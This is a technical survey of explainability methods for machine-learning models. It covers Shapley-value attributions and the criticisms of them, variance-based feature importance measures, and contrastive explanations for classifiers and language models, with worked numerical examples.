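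*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a model with two binary features, x1 and x2. The model returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it returns 1.5 when x2 = 1 and −0.5 when x2 = 0. For the case (1, 1), x1 alone determines the prediction, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not.

With all four inputs equally common, the average prediction is 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 when x1 is known, 1.25 when x2 is known and 1 when both are. Revealing x1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its average score is 0. Revealing x2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average score is 0.25. x2 therefore gets all the credit, even though x1 decides the outcome. Conditional averages would give the same scores, because the features are independent.

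Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked how often irrelevant features outscore relevant ones, ignoring signs, across all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. This happened for at least one input in 61.7% of the functions. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, and one bad input is enough to count the function, so the rates per input are lower, at most 10% and 0.16%. Few real models resemble a randomly chosen function. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones with any number of yes/no features, but doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

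One function among the 1.9% illustrates the dispute. It returns 1 only if x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0 and x1 is irrelevant, since changing it alone makes no difference. Yet x1 scores 0.172, while each of the others scores −0.120. Learning that x1 = 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, which is part of what the score measures. A defender of Shapley scores can therefore reply that the scores explain how far the output is from the average, and that x1 does affect that distance.

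The critics consider this dependence on other cases a defect. If both outputs for x1 = 0 in the two-feature example were changed to 0, the model would still return 1 whenever x1 = 1, but the scores for (1, 1) would change from 0 and 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.

Another objection is that relevance depends on an arbitrary definition. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that an irrelevant feature stays irrelevant if one counts only the sets with the fewest features. Others object that the examples are all discrete, and Létoffé and colleagues respond with a continuous model that has the same problem.

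*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the value function, so the group keeps the Shapley formula and replaces that function with one that equals 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the two-feature example, x1 now scores 1 and x2 scores 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about answers to database queries, also reports theoretical drawbacks of SHAP scores and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value.

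With this repair, the attributions no longer depend on the size of the prediction. The lending applicant scores 70 only with both features, so each feature gets 0.5 in both cases A and B. These attributions show that both features are necessary, but not how many points each contributes. A regression model also needs a threshold for how far the output may move and still count as the same prediction.

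Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP with those from nuSHAP, a program that estimates the repaired scores. They used a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The mean similarity was 0.84 on a small data set about iris flowers, below 0.25 on six of the eleven data sets, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, which seems too strong for the smaller data sets. One would also expect low similarity between tools that measure different things, and it can't establish which ranking helps people more.

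### When methods disagree

Two explanation methods often rank features differently for the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that they compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Many such disagreements don't mean that either method has made a mistake. Integrated gradients with a reference of (0, 0) gives the lending applicant 30 and 40, marginal SHAP in case B gives 17 and 22, and all four numbers are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends a series of checks before anybody reports a disagreement:

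1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and references.
3. Rerun each method with more samples or steps to see how much of the gap is approximation error.
4. Call it a real disagreement only if a gap remains after everything else matches.

Laberge (2024), in *Trustworthy Additive Explanations of Machine Learning Models through Increased Alignment*, tries to reduce disagreement between explanation methods rather than pick the best one. He thinks quality measures can't determine which explanation is best, because the result depends on the measure used. He places the methods in a common mathematical framework and shows that when they all agree, they give the explanation of an additive model, which is a sum of one-feature functions. He treats three sources of disagreement separately: interactions between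 features, the choice of a subsample of the data, and several models fitting about equally well.

Without the interaction term 40·x1·x2 in the lending example, marginal SHAP and integrated gradients from the average input would both give the applicant scores of 5 and 10. Grouping features that interact, or splitting the data into regions as REPID and GADGET do, brings a model closer to having no interactions. But it doesn't make marginal and conditional scores agree. Even without the interaction, the conditional scores in case B would be 6.5 and 8.5, because the features would still be correlated.

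Subsampling allows deliberate manipulation, and Laberge studies an audit in which somebody cherry-picks the rows. In an extreme case, a lender who used only applicants with a missed payment as the background could truthfully report a score of 0 for the missed payment.

### What to report with the scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive scores. Four of the items concern how to judge the scores: the mathematical conditions that the method meets, checks that the scores respond to changes in the model or its training data, measures of accuracy and stability, and known weaknesses. The other six specify the calculation, and changing any of them can change the numbers. Here they are with the two items on sampling combined:

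| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model and the exact output | A feature that adds 1 to the log-odds may add 0.23 to one patient's probability and less than 0.01 to another's. |
| What counts as a feature, and any change made for display | In case B, two copies of the missed payment get 10.67 each, but 18.5 as one feature. Plotting absolute values hides the signs. |
| The reference or background data | The applicant's scores are 30 and 40 against (0, 0), but 17 and 22 against random applicants from case B. |
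| The value function | With the same applicants, conditional averages give 18.5 and 20.5. |
| The path or sampling method, with the number of steps or samples | One random order gives either 9 and 30 or 25 and 14, where the exact marginal scores are 17 and 22. |

One sentence can state all of this for the lending example: "We explain one applicant's risk score with two features, using exact Shapley values and marginal averages over all applicants in case B."

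## Dividing the variation of a whole model among its features

Additive scores explain one prediction at a time, but a lender may also want to know which feature matters most across all applicants. Averaging the scores doesn't help, because each feature's scores in case A average 0 over the four kinds of applicant. People often average the absolute values instead, which gives 15 for the missed payment and 20 for the second loan, but these averages don't add up to any stated total. Variance-based methods divide the variance of the model's predictions (their average squared distance from the mean) among the features. This variance describes the whole model, and in case A it is 725.

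### Splitting the variance into uncorrelated pieces

The usual way to split the variance is a decomposition by Wassily Hoeffding that Ilya Sobol' developed for studying computer models. Its name is functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give the construction for independent features:

1. Start with a constant, the mean prediction.
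2. For each feature, average the model over all the other features and subtract the constant. This gives one curve per feature.
3. For each pair of features, average the model over the remaining features, then subtract the constant and the pair's two curves. This gives the pair's interaction.
4. Continue in the same way with larger groups.

The pieces add up to the model:

f = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

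The average in step 2 is the definition of partial dependence, so each one-feature piece is the centred partial dependence curve. In case A the pieces are as follows:

| Applicant (x1, x2) | Constant | x1 | x2 | Interaction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | −15 | −20 | +10 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 25 | +15 | −20 | −10 | 10 |
| (0, 1) | 25 | −15 | +20 | −10 | 20 |
| (1, 1) | 25 | +15 | +20 | +10 | 70 |
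| Variance | 0 | 225 | 400 | 100 | 725 |

The variances add up because the pieces are uncorrelated. Each piece averages zero when any one of its features varies while the others stay fixed. Of any two different pieces, at least one contains a feature that the other lacks. As that feature varies, the piece that contains it averages zero and the other doesn't change, so their product averages zero. This argument requires independent features, since otherwise the other features would tend to change too.

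### Sobol' indices and Shapley effects

Dividing each variance by 725 gives the Sobol' indices, which are 31% for the missed payment, 55% for the second loan and 14% for the interaction. The index of a single feature is called its first-order index. A feature's total index also includes every interaction involving it, so it is 325/725 = 45% for the missed payment and 69% for the second loan.

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) lists different uses for the two kinds of index in engineering. An input with a high first-order index is worth measuring more precisely. In case A, learning whether applicants have missed a payment would reduce the variance by 225 on average. Engineers can fix an input with a total index of zero at any value without losing information.

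Neither first-order nor total indices divide a model's whole variation among its features. Cho and Joseph (2026) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that first-order indices add up to at most 100% because they leave out interactions, while total indices add up to at least 100% because they count each interaction once for every feature involved. In case A the sums are 86% and 114%. The gap can be much larger. If a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent, evenly split yes/no features is "yes", and 0 otherwise, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 100%.

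Shapley effects, which Art Owen introduced in 2014, add up to the model's total variance. They apply the Shapley formula to a different value function, the variance that a set of features explains. When the features are independent, the formula divides each interaction's variance equally among the features involved, so a feature's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total indices. The missed payment gets 225 + 50 = 275 and the second loan gets 400 + 50 = 450, or 38% and 62% of the total.

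Some analysts rank features by how much their partial dependence curves vary. Palar and colleagues point out that this measures only the first-order effect. They instead take the standard deviation of each ICE line and average these over all cases. For the missed payment in case A, the two kinds of ICE line have standard deviations of 5 and 25. The average is 15, the same as for the partial dependence curve, because both lines rise. A second measure is how much the standard deviations differ from line to line. A difference shows that the feature interacts with others.

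### The additive share and the H-statistic

The one-feature pieces account for 625 of the 725 in case A. Selbæk and Hammer define a model's additive share as

R²_add = 1 − E[(f − f_add)²] / Var(f),

where f_add is the mean prediction plus all the centred partial dependence curves. In case A the additive share is 625/725, or 86%. With independent features no other sum of one-feature curves can do better, so the remaining 14% of the variance cannot appear in any set of one-feature plots.

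The additive share doesn't show which features interact. For that, Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, compare the partial dependence surface for two features with the sum of their separate curves. With everything centred to average zero, their H-statistic is

H²ⱼₖ = Σ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σ PDⱼₖ²,

where both sums run over the rows of data. With only two features, the surface is the model itself, so H² in case A is 100/725, the same 14%. Its square root, H, is 0.37, so readers need to know which of the two a plot shows. Similar formulas test whether a feature interacts with any other and whether three features interact jointly.

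The denominator of H² is the variance of the two-feature surface, not of the whole model. Suppose the lender's model also added 100 points for a third, independent yes/no feature that half the applicants have. The variance of the predictions would rise to 3,225, and the interaction would account for only 3% of it, but H² for the first two features would still be 14%. A pair of features can therefore have a high H² even if it hardly affects the predictions. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the whole model's variance to find influential interactions.

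H² is rarely exactly zero, even if the real relationship has no interactions. Friedman and Popescu therefore compare it with results from artificial data without interactions, as in the visual test for ICE plots. To make such data, they fit a model without interactions, shuffle its errors among the rows and add them back to its predictions.

### What moves the prediction and what lowers the error

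None of these indices uses the real outcomes, so a feature can get a high index even if it makes the predictions worse. Other measures ask how much a feature lowers the model's error. The most familiar is permutation importance, which Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write as

PFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

Here Y is the outcome, L is a measure of error such as squared error, X₋ⱼ stands for the features other than j, and X̃ⱼ is feature j with its values shuffled among the rows.

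Suppose the lending formula gives the correct average outcome for each kind of applicant in case A. Shuffling x1 changes its value for half the applicants and moves their predictions by 10 or 50 points, so the squared error rises by ½ · (100 + 2,500)/2 = 650. For x2 it rises by 1,000. The two increases add up to 1,650, although the model's squared error is only 725 lower than if it predicted 25 for everybody. According to *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021), permutation importance is twice the variance in the total index when the features are independent and the model is accurate. Here that gives 2 · 325 = 650 for x1 and 2 · 500 = 1,000 for x2.

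SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) does add up. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley formula to the value function

v(S) = E[L(f_∅, Y)] − E[L(f_S(X_S), Y)],

where f_∅ is the mean prediction and f_S is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The SAGE values sum to the total reduction in error. If the lending formula is correct, they are 275 and 450, the same as the Shapley effects. According to Covert and colleagues, the two agree in general only for the squared error and a model that predicts the true average outcome.

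They can differ when a model is overfitted. Suppose the formula and applicants are the same, but missed payments have nothing to do with the outcome. The true average is 5 for applicants without a second loan and 45 for those with one, and the model has learned its use of x1 from noise.

| Measure | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley effect | 275 | 450 | 725 |
| Permutation importance | 0 | 800 | 800 |
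| SAGE | −275 | 350 | 75 |

The missed payment causes 38% of the variance in the predictions, so an applicant has reason to care about it. But it makes the predictions less accurate, so its SAGE value is negative. Its permutation importance doesn't reflect this harm. It is zero because shuffling replaces one irrelevant value with another. These numbers are for new data. On the training data, the feature might appear useful because the model has fitted the noise there.

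Permutation importance can also be positive for a feature that causes no variation in the model's predictions on unshuffled data. In a counterexample by Ewald and colleagues, x2 is an exact copy of x1, neither is related to the outcome, and the model returns x1 − x2. Its prediction on unshuffled data is always 0, so there is no variance to divide. But shuffling x1 breaks the match with x2 and raises the squared error from 1 to 3, which gives x1 an importance of 2.

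Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by retraining models on thousands of random sets of features and checking whether the summed importance of each set predicted the retrained model's performance. SAGE did slightly better than permutation importance on bank marketing data, with a correlation of 0.994 against 0.992, and both reached 0.957 on credit quality data. Removing one feature at a time and retraining reached only 0.262 on the credit data. SAGE also helped to find faults. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in the bank's test data, the SAGE value of that feature fell sharply.

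### When the pieces overlap

All the sums for the variance require the features to be independent. In case B the predictions have a variance of 1,049. x1 alone explains 729 of it and x2 alone explains 841. Together these come to 1,570, more than the total, because each feature carries information about the other.

| Index | x1, case A | x2, case A | x1, case B | x2, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
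| First-order | 31% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Total | 45% | 69% | 20% | 31% |
| Shapley effect | 38% | 62% | 45% | 55% |

The total indices in case B are lower than the first-order indices because they measure only the variance that remains once the other feature is known.

Permutation importance is also distorted. In case B, it is still 650 for the missed payment if the model is accurate, but twice the variance in the total index is now only 416. Bénard and colleagues prove that an extra term appears when features are dependent, and they propose a corrected measure for random forests. They also find that the main software packages for random forests use three definitions of permutation importance, which can rank features differently.

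Giles Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA, which builds on work by Charles Stone, relaxes the requirement that all pieces be uncorrelated with each other. An interaction must still be uncorrelated with the curves of its own features, but those curves may be correlated. In case B this again gives curves of ±15 and ±20, with variances of 225 and 400, and an interaction with a variance of 64. The remaining 360 comes from the correlation between the two curves and cannot be assigned to either feature alone.

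*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) builds sensitivity indices on this decomposition. Each piece gets its own variance plus its covariance with the pieces it overlaps, so x1 gets 225 + 180 = 405 and x2 gets 400 + 180 = 580. Owen and Prieur object that such an index can be negative. This would happen here if 90% of applicants had exactly one of the two features. The covariance would then be −240, and the missed payment would get 225 − 240 = −15, while a feature that the model ignores would get 0.

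Their other objection is that the decomposition requires every combination of feature values to be not much rarer than it would be if the features were independent. Case B meets this condition, but data with impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, do not. Even two correlated features that follow a bell curve violate it. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that a unique decomposition exists under two other conditions, one of which excludes features that exactly determine one another.

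Owen and Prieur prefer Shapley effects, which are never negative and add up to the model's total variation. But, like conditional Shapley scores, they give credit to features that the model doesn't use. If a model returns x1, a second feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with x1 gets 0.9²/2, or about 40%, of the variation. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) adds that Shapley effects cannot separate interaction from dependence. The 45% for the missed payment in case B includes both.

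Proportional marginal effects, a newer measure that Cho and Joseph build on, avoid most of this unearned credit. For two features, they divide the model's variation in proportion to the total indices, which gives 39% and 61% in case B. A feature that adds nothing once the other is known gets zero. In a three-feature example by Cho and Joseph, a feature with a coefficient of 0.001 had a correlation of 0.9 with an important one. Its Shapley effect was 20%, while its proportional marginal effect was less than a millionth.

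The H-statistic and the additive share are also less reliable when features are dependent. If x1 always equals x2 and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, x1·x2 and (x1² + x2²)/2 give the same predictions, but H² is 6% for the first formula and 0 for the second. The additive share of x1·x2 is 94%, although the second formula, a sum of one-feature curves, matches it exactly.

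## Explaining why the model chose one output over another

Additive scores divide a single number, but many models choose among several outputs. A classifier picks a class from a fixed list, and a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. People who ask why the model picked one output often have a particular alternative in mind. A contrastive attribution explains the difference between the two outputs.

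### Fact and foil

The idea comes from philosophy. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes, but any event has many causes, and few of them belong in an explanation. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine occurred this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it occurred in India rather than in other countries. Which cause to mention depends on both the fact (what occurred) and the foil (the alternative).

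According to Lipton, a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser rule, which accepts any cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil. Lewis explained why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing his invitation from Monash. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, Lewis's rule would still accept the Monash invitation, even though it would no longer explain the choice. Lipton's rule would reject it, because the Oxford invitation would be its counterpart. Contrastive attribution similarly cancels out evidence that supports both outputs equally.

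In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and concluded that people ask why one event happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the other event. The paper brought this idea to the attention of AI researchers.

If an explanation doesn't state its foil, the alternative outcome used for comparison, a listener may assume the wrong one and misread a correct explanation. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, give the example of a company that hires a candidate. A relevant degree may explain why the company hired this person rather than nobody, but not why it preferred this person to another candidate with the same degree. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) therefore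 proposes a foil that reflects the reasoning of the person who receives the explanation. It also distinguishes contrastive explanations, which compare two outcomes, from counterfactuals, which compare two inputs.

### Attributing the difference between two outputs

Before a classifier or language model reports probabilities, it computes a raw score for every possible output, called a logit. An analyst can use the logits to make a contrastive attribution:

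1. Take the output to explain as the fact, and choose a foil.
2. Subtract the foil's logit from the fact's logit.
3. Divide this difference among the input features with any method for additive scores.

The difference has a simple meaning. The model turns the logits z into probabilities with the formula p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), where the sum runs over all outputs. The fact and the foil have the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

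log(p_fact / p_foil) = z_fact − z_foil.

The difference between the logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. No other output affects it.

Suppose an input contains two words, A and B, and the logits of the fact and the foil are both 0 without them. Word A adds 3 to both logits. Word B adds 1 to the fact's logit and subtracts 1 from the foil's.

| | Effect on the fact | Effect on the foil | Difference |
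|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Word B | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In the ordinary explanation of the fact, word A contributes 3 and word B contributes 1, but word B accounts for the whole contrast. The fact scores 2 higher than the foil, which makes it e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Without word B, the two outputs would be equally probable.

The last column is the first column minus the second. For any method with the linearity property, such as the Shapley value or integrated gradients, an analyst can likewise get contrastive scores by subtracting one set of ordinary scores from another. This subtraction doesn't work for methods that discard the sign of an effect.

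Subtracting probabilities instead of logits can make a part of the input look important when it has no effect on the choice between the fact and the foil. Suppose the fact has a probability of 0.9 and the foil 0.001, and masking some part of the input halves both. The fact is still 900 times as probable as the foil, so the part doesn't affect the choice between them. But the fact's probability has dropped by 0.45 and the foil's by only 0.0005, so the part gets a score of nearly 0.45.

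In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) found that contrastive scores for speech translation models can be almost the same as ordinary scores. The English sentence "I am curious" doesn't state the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation has to use either the masculine "curioso" or the feminine "curiosa". To find out which sounds decide the form, they masked parts of the recording and measured the effect on the probabilities of the chosen word (the fact) and the alternative (the foil). In translations into French, scores based on the difference between the two probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary scores for the chosen word, so they were hardly contrastive. The correlation fell to 0.33 when they instead used the fact's share of the two probabilities, p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil), which depends only on the difference between the logits.

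They also deleted the highest-scoring parts of the recordings. When the scores were based on the difference in probabilities, deleting 2% left fewer than 20% of cases in which the model still produced either form of the word, so the deletion had mostly destroyed the word instead of changing its gender. When the scores were based on the share, the model still produced one of the two forms in more than 30% of cases after 20% was deleted. Deleting the top 5% changed more than 70% of the remaining feminine forms to masculine ones. The reverse change never happened in more than about 30% of cases, perhaps because the model uses the masculine form by default and not in response to a particular sound that could be deleted.

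### Keeping only what separates two classes

Jacovi and colleagues had introduced this share as a measure for text classifiers, together with a way to remove everything from a model's internal representation that doesn't bear on the contrast. The last layer of such a classifier receives a list of numbers h that represents the text. Each class has its own list of weights w, and its logit is the weighted sum w·h. The difference between two logits is therefore u·h, where u = w_fact − w_foil. Jacovi and colleagues keep only the part of h that lies in the direction of u:

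h_contrast = u (u·h) / (u·u).

In the example with two words, h = (1, 1) means that both words are present. The weights are (3, 1) for the fact and (3, −1) for the foil, so u = (0, 2) and h_contrast = (0, 1). The entry for word A is now 0, and the difference between the logits is still 2.

To test whether a feature matters for the contrast, the method removes it and measures how far the fact's share of the two outputs' combined probability falls. Removing word B would lower the share from 0.88 to 0.5, while removing word A would leave it unchanged. Words can be removed by masking them. For a more abstract feature, such as a person's gender, the method removes all the directions in h from which a linear classifier could predict it.

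One test used a model that takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier research had shown that such models tend to output "implies" when the two sentences share most of their words. Removing the information about shared words lowered the share of "implies" by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral", but by only 0.006 when the foil was "contradicts". An ordinary explanation would show that shared words matter, but not that they matter almost entirely for the choice between "implies" and "neutral".

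Another test used a model that predicts which of 27 professions a short biography describes. Of all pairs of professions, gender mattered most to the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney", with a drop of 0.804. The next-largest drop was 0.225, for "professor" over "teacher". In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men.

When Jacovi and colleagues masked only names and pronouns, the drop for paralegal and attorney was just 0.105. This may be because other words also reveal gender, or because removing the directions linked to gender also removed some information about the professions. The 0.804 drop is therefore not a reliable measure of bias. A drop near zero wouldn't rule out bias either, because the method removes only linear information from the last layer, and earlier layers may already have used the feature.

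### Choosing the next word

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied the idea to language models. The word a language model chooses has to fit the grammar, tense and meaning all at once, and an ordinary explanation mixes the evidence for all three. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary scores usually give most of the credit to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But that doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking", which also end in "-ing". The main evidence for "barking" over "crying" was "dog", and over "walking" it was "stop".

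They adapted three existing methods. In the simplest, erasure, an analyst blanks out one input token i at a time and computes

score_i = [z_fact(x) − z_fact(x without i)] − [z_foil(x) − z_foil(x without i)].

This requires an extra run of the model for every token. The other two methods use gradients and need only one backward pass.

Yin and Neubig tested the scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should highlight "teenagers". For GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally identified the deciding word more accurately than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the predicted one.

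They then tested whether the explanations help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning each saw 400 sentence beginnings with two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had rated more likely. GPT-2 was right in half the cases.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
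| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

With both methods, students guessed more accurately when they saw contrastive explanations than when they saw ordinary ones. Yin and Neubig report that the differences are statistically significant, though they amount to only about one and a half percentage points. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when someone looking for faults most needs help, students did little better than chance whichever explanation they saw. For erasure, students rated contrastive explanations useful 18 percentage points more often than ordinary ones, a much larger gain than the one in accuracy.

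Contrastive explanations can also show which alternatives a model rules out using the same evidence. Yin and Neubig computed explanations for common words against 10,000 foils each and grouped foils with similar explanations. When the fact was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". GPT-2 often relied on first names to choose between male and female pronouns. When it chose wrongly, the text often contained a gender-neutral name or a name of the other gender.

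### Do people explain this way?

One argument for contrastive explanations is that they resemble the way people explain things. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, using 100 short biographies of people in five medical professions. For each biography, three annotators marked the words that showed why the person was, say, a nurse, and three others marked the words that showed why the person was a nurse rather than a physician.

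Annotators marked 4 words on average for the contrastive question and 8 for the ordinary one. In the biography of a surgeon, they marked "medical degree" only for the ordinary question, presumably because physicians have one too. But annotators agreed with each other about as much when they had answered different questions as when they had answered the same one.

Eberle and colleagues also computed ordinary and contrastive scores for three kinds of language model, each in three sizes, and compared the highest-scoring words with the words people had marked. Agreement was similar whether or not the scores or the human answers were contrastive, differing by at most 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They conclude that people don't necessarily explain things contrastively.

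The two kinds of scores were often similar. On the biographies, their rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. For RoBERTa, they were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer. When RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative, the correlation was above 0.99. With only two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so a contrast adds nothing.

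These results are compatible with those of Yin and Neubig. Five professions leave far fewer alternatives than a whole vocabulary, and people explaining why somebody is a nurse may well think of other medical jobs without being told to. T5's contrastive scores differed most from the ordinary ones, and it is the only one of the three models that writes its answer as text instead of choosing from a list of classes. Eberle and colleagues expect contrasts to be most useful for models that generate text.

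### Tracing errors on standard tests

Contrasts can be used to find out why a language model made a mistake. The wrong token is the fact and a correct one is the foil. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this on failures from four standard tests. They used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models, to divide the difference between the two logits among the input tokens. An input token with a positive score supported the error, and one with a negative score supported the correct alternative.

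For each failure, the researchers first had to find the token where the answer went wrong. Four large language models each proposed one, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. Replacing the wrong token with the foil then had to lead the model to a correct answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil.

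| Test | Type of task | Failures collected | Failures with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with software tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Tan and colleagues therefore excluded most failures before the analysis. On IFEval and GAIA2, they found no suitable foil for about two thirds of the failures. On EvalPlus, they couldn't identify the first wrong token in 43% of cases. The strict test makes the remaining pairs easy to interpret, but it selects failures that a single token can repair, so the results may not apply to errors that build up over many steps.

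The failures came from small models, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, with those on GAIA2 coming from Qwen3-4B. In one IFEval task, the user wanted a travel plan for Japan in a Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma instead of "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against the comma, but it didn't get a negative score in Qwen3-0.6B, though it did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

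The most common pattern in failures on all four tests was that a relevant token had too little influence. In other cases, an irrelevant token had too much influence, and some failures showed both patterns.

When the input scores didn't explain an output, Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the model's layers. In one task, the model had to repeat the request and then give its answer in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it wrote "First", copying a word from the instructions, instead of opening the brackets. The earlier bracket token had a strongly negative score, so the input scores alone didn't show why the model chose "First". The trace showed that the evidence for the bracket overtook the evidence for "First" at layer 16, but "First" gained more in the later layers.

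On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input scores showed a pattern in most of the usable cases. On MATH, tracing the layers still left a large share of the failures unexplained. In one failure, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175 to the power of 20 and wrote 0 instead of 1 after "1.4". No word in the prompt causes an arithmetic slip like this. Tan and colleagues think explaining it would require looking at individual neurons.

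These findings come from a small sample. An appendix with more detailed statistics reports only 57 usable failures from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, fewer than the percentages in the table imply. The input scores showed a pattern in 34 of them.

Recognising a pattern also takes judgment. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases on whether the scores explained the failure. After the discussion, they agreed in 88% of EvalPlus cases. Tan and colleagues do not report a second figure for the other two tests.

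A masking test gives firmer evidence that the scores identify tokens that influence the output. For 60 model errors, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients, which failed in 3.3% of cases. Any change counted as a success, even if the new token was also wrong.

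Tan and colleagues also ran larger models on the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B. These models usually gave the correct token the higher logit, and the instructions' scores became clearly negative. The same happened during the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think, with the largest changes early. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models and further training correct errors for the right reasons.

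That conclusion seems too strong. The scores are shares of the difference between the logits, so when the difference becomes negative, some of the scores must too. Only where the change occurs is informative. The score for the instructions did shift towards the correct token, but so did the scores for the rest of the request and the answer written so far.

### Earlier words as causes or as part of the answer

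A language model reads its own earlier words when it chooses the next one. These words are inputs to the current step, but they are also part of the answer that somebody may want to explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst settles such matters. A complete description, which Nguyen calls a contract, states five things:

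- the quantity that the scores divide, such as a logit or a probability
- what stays fixed during the calculation
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole answer
- how the model generates its output
- which features can receive a score.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token is scored, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because these words make an adjective likely. If the analyst keeps the French words in place but scores only the prompt, most of the credit goes to "black". Both results are correct, but Nguyen warns against reading the first as evidence that the prompt hardly mattered, a mistake he calls the self-attribution fallacy. Someone who makes this mistake while investigating a false statement in a summary might blame the model's own earlier words and never check which passage of the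 source document led to the error.

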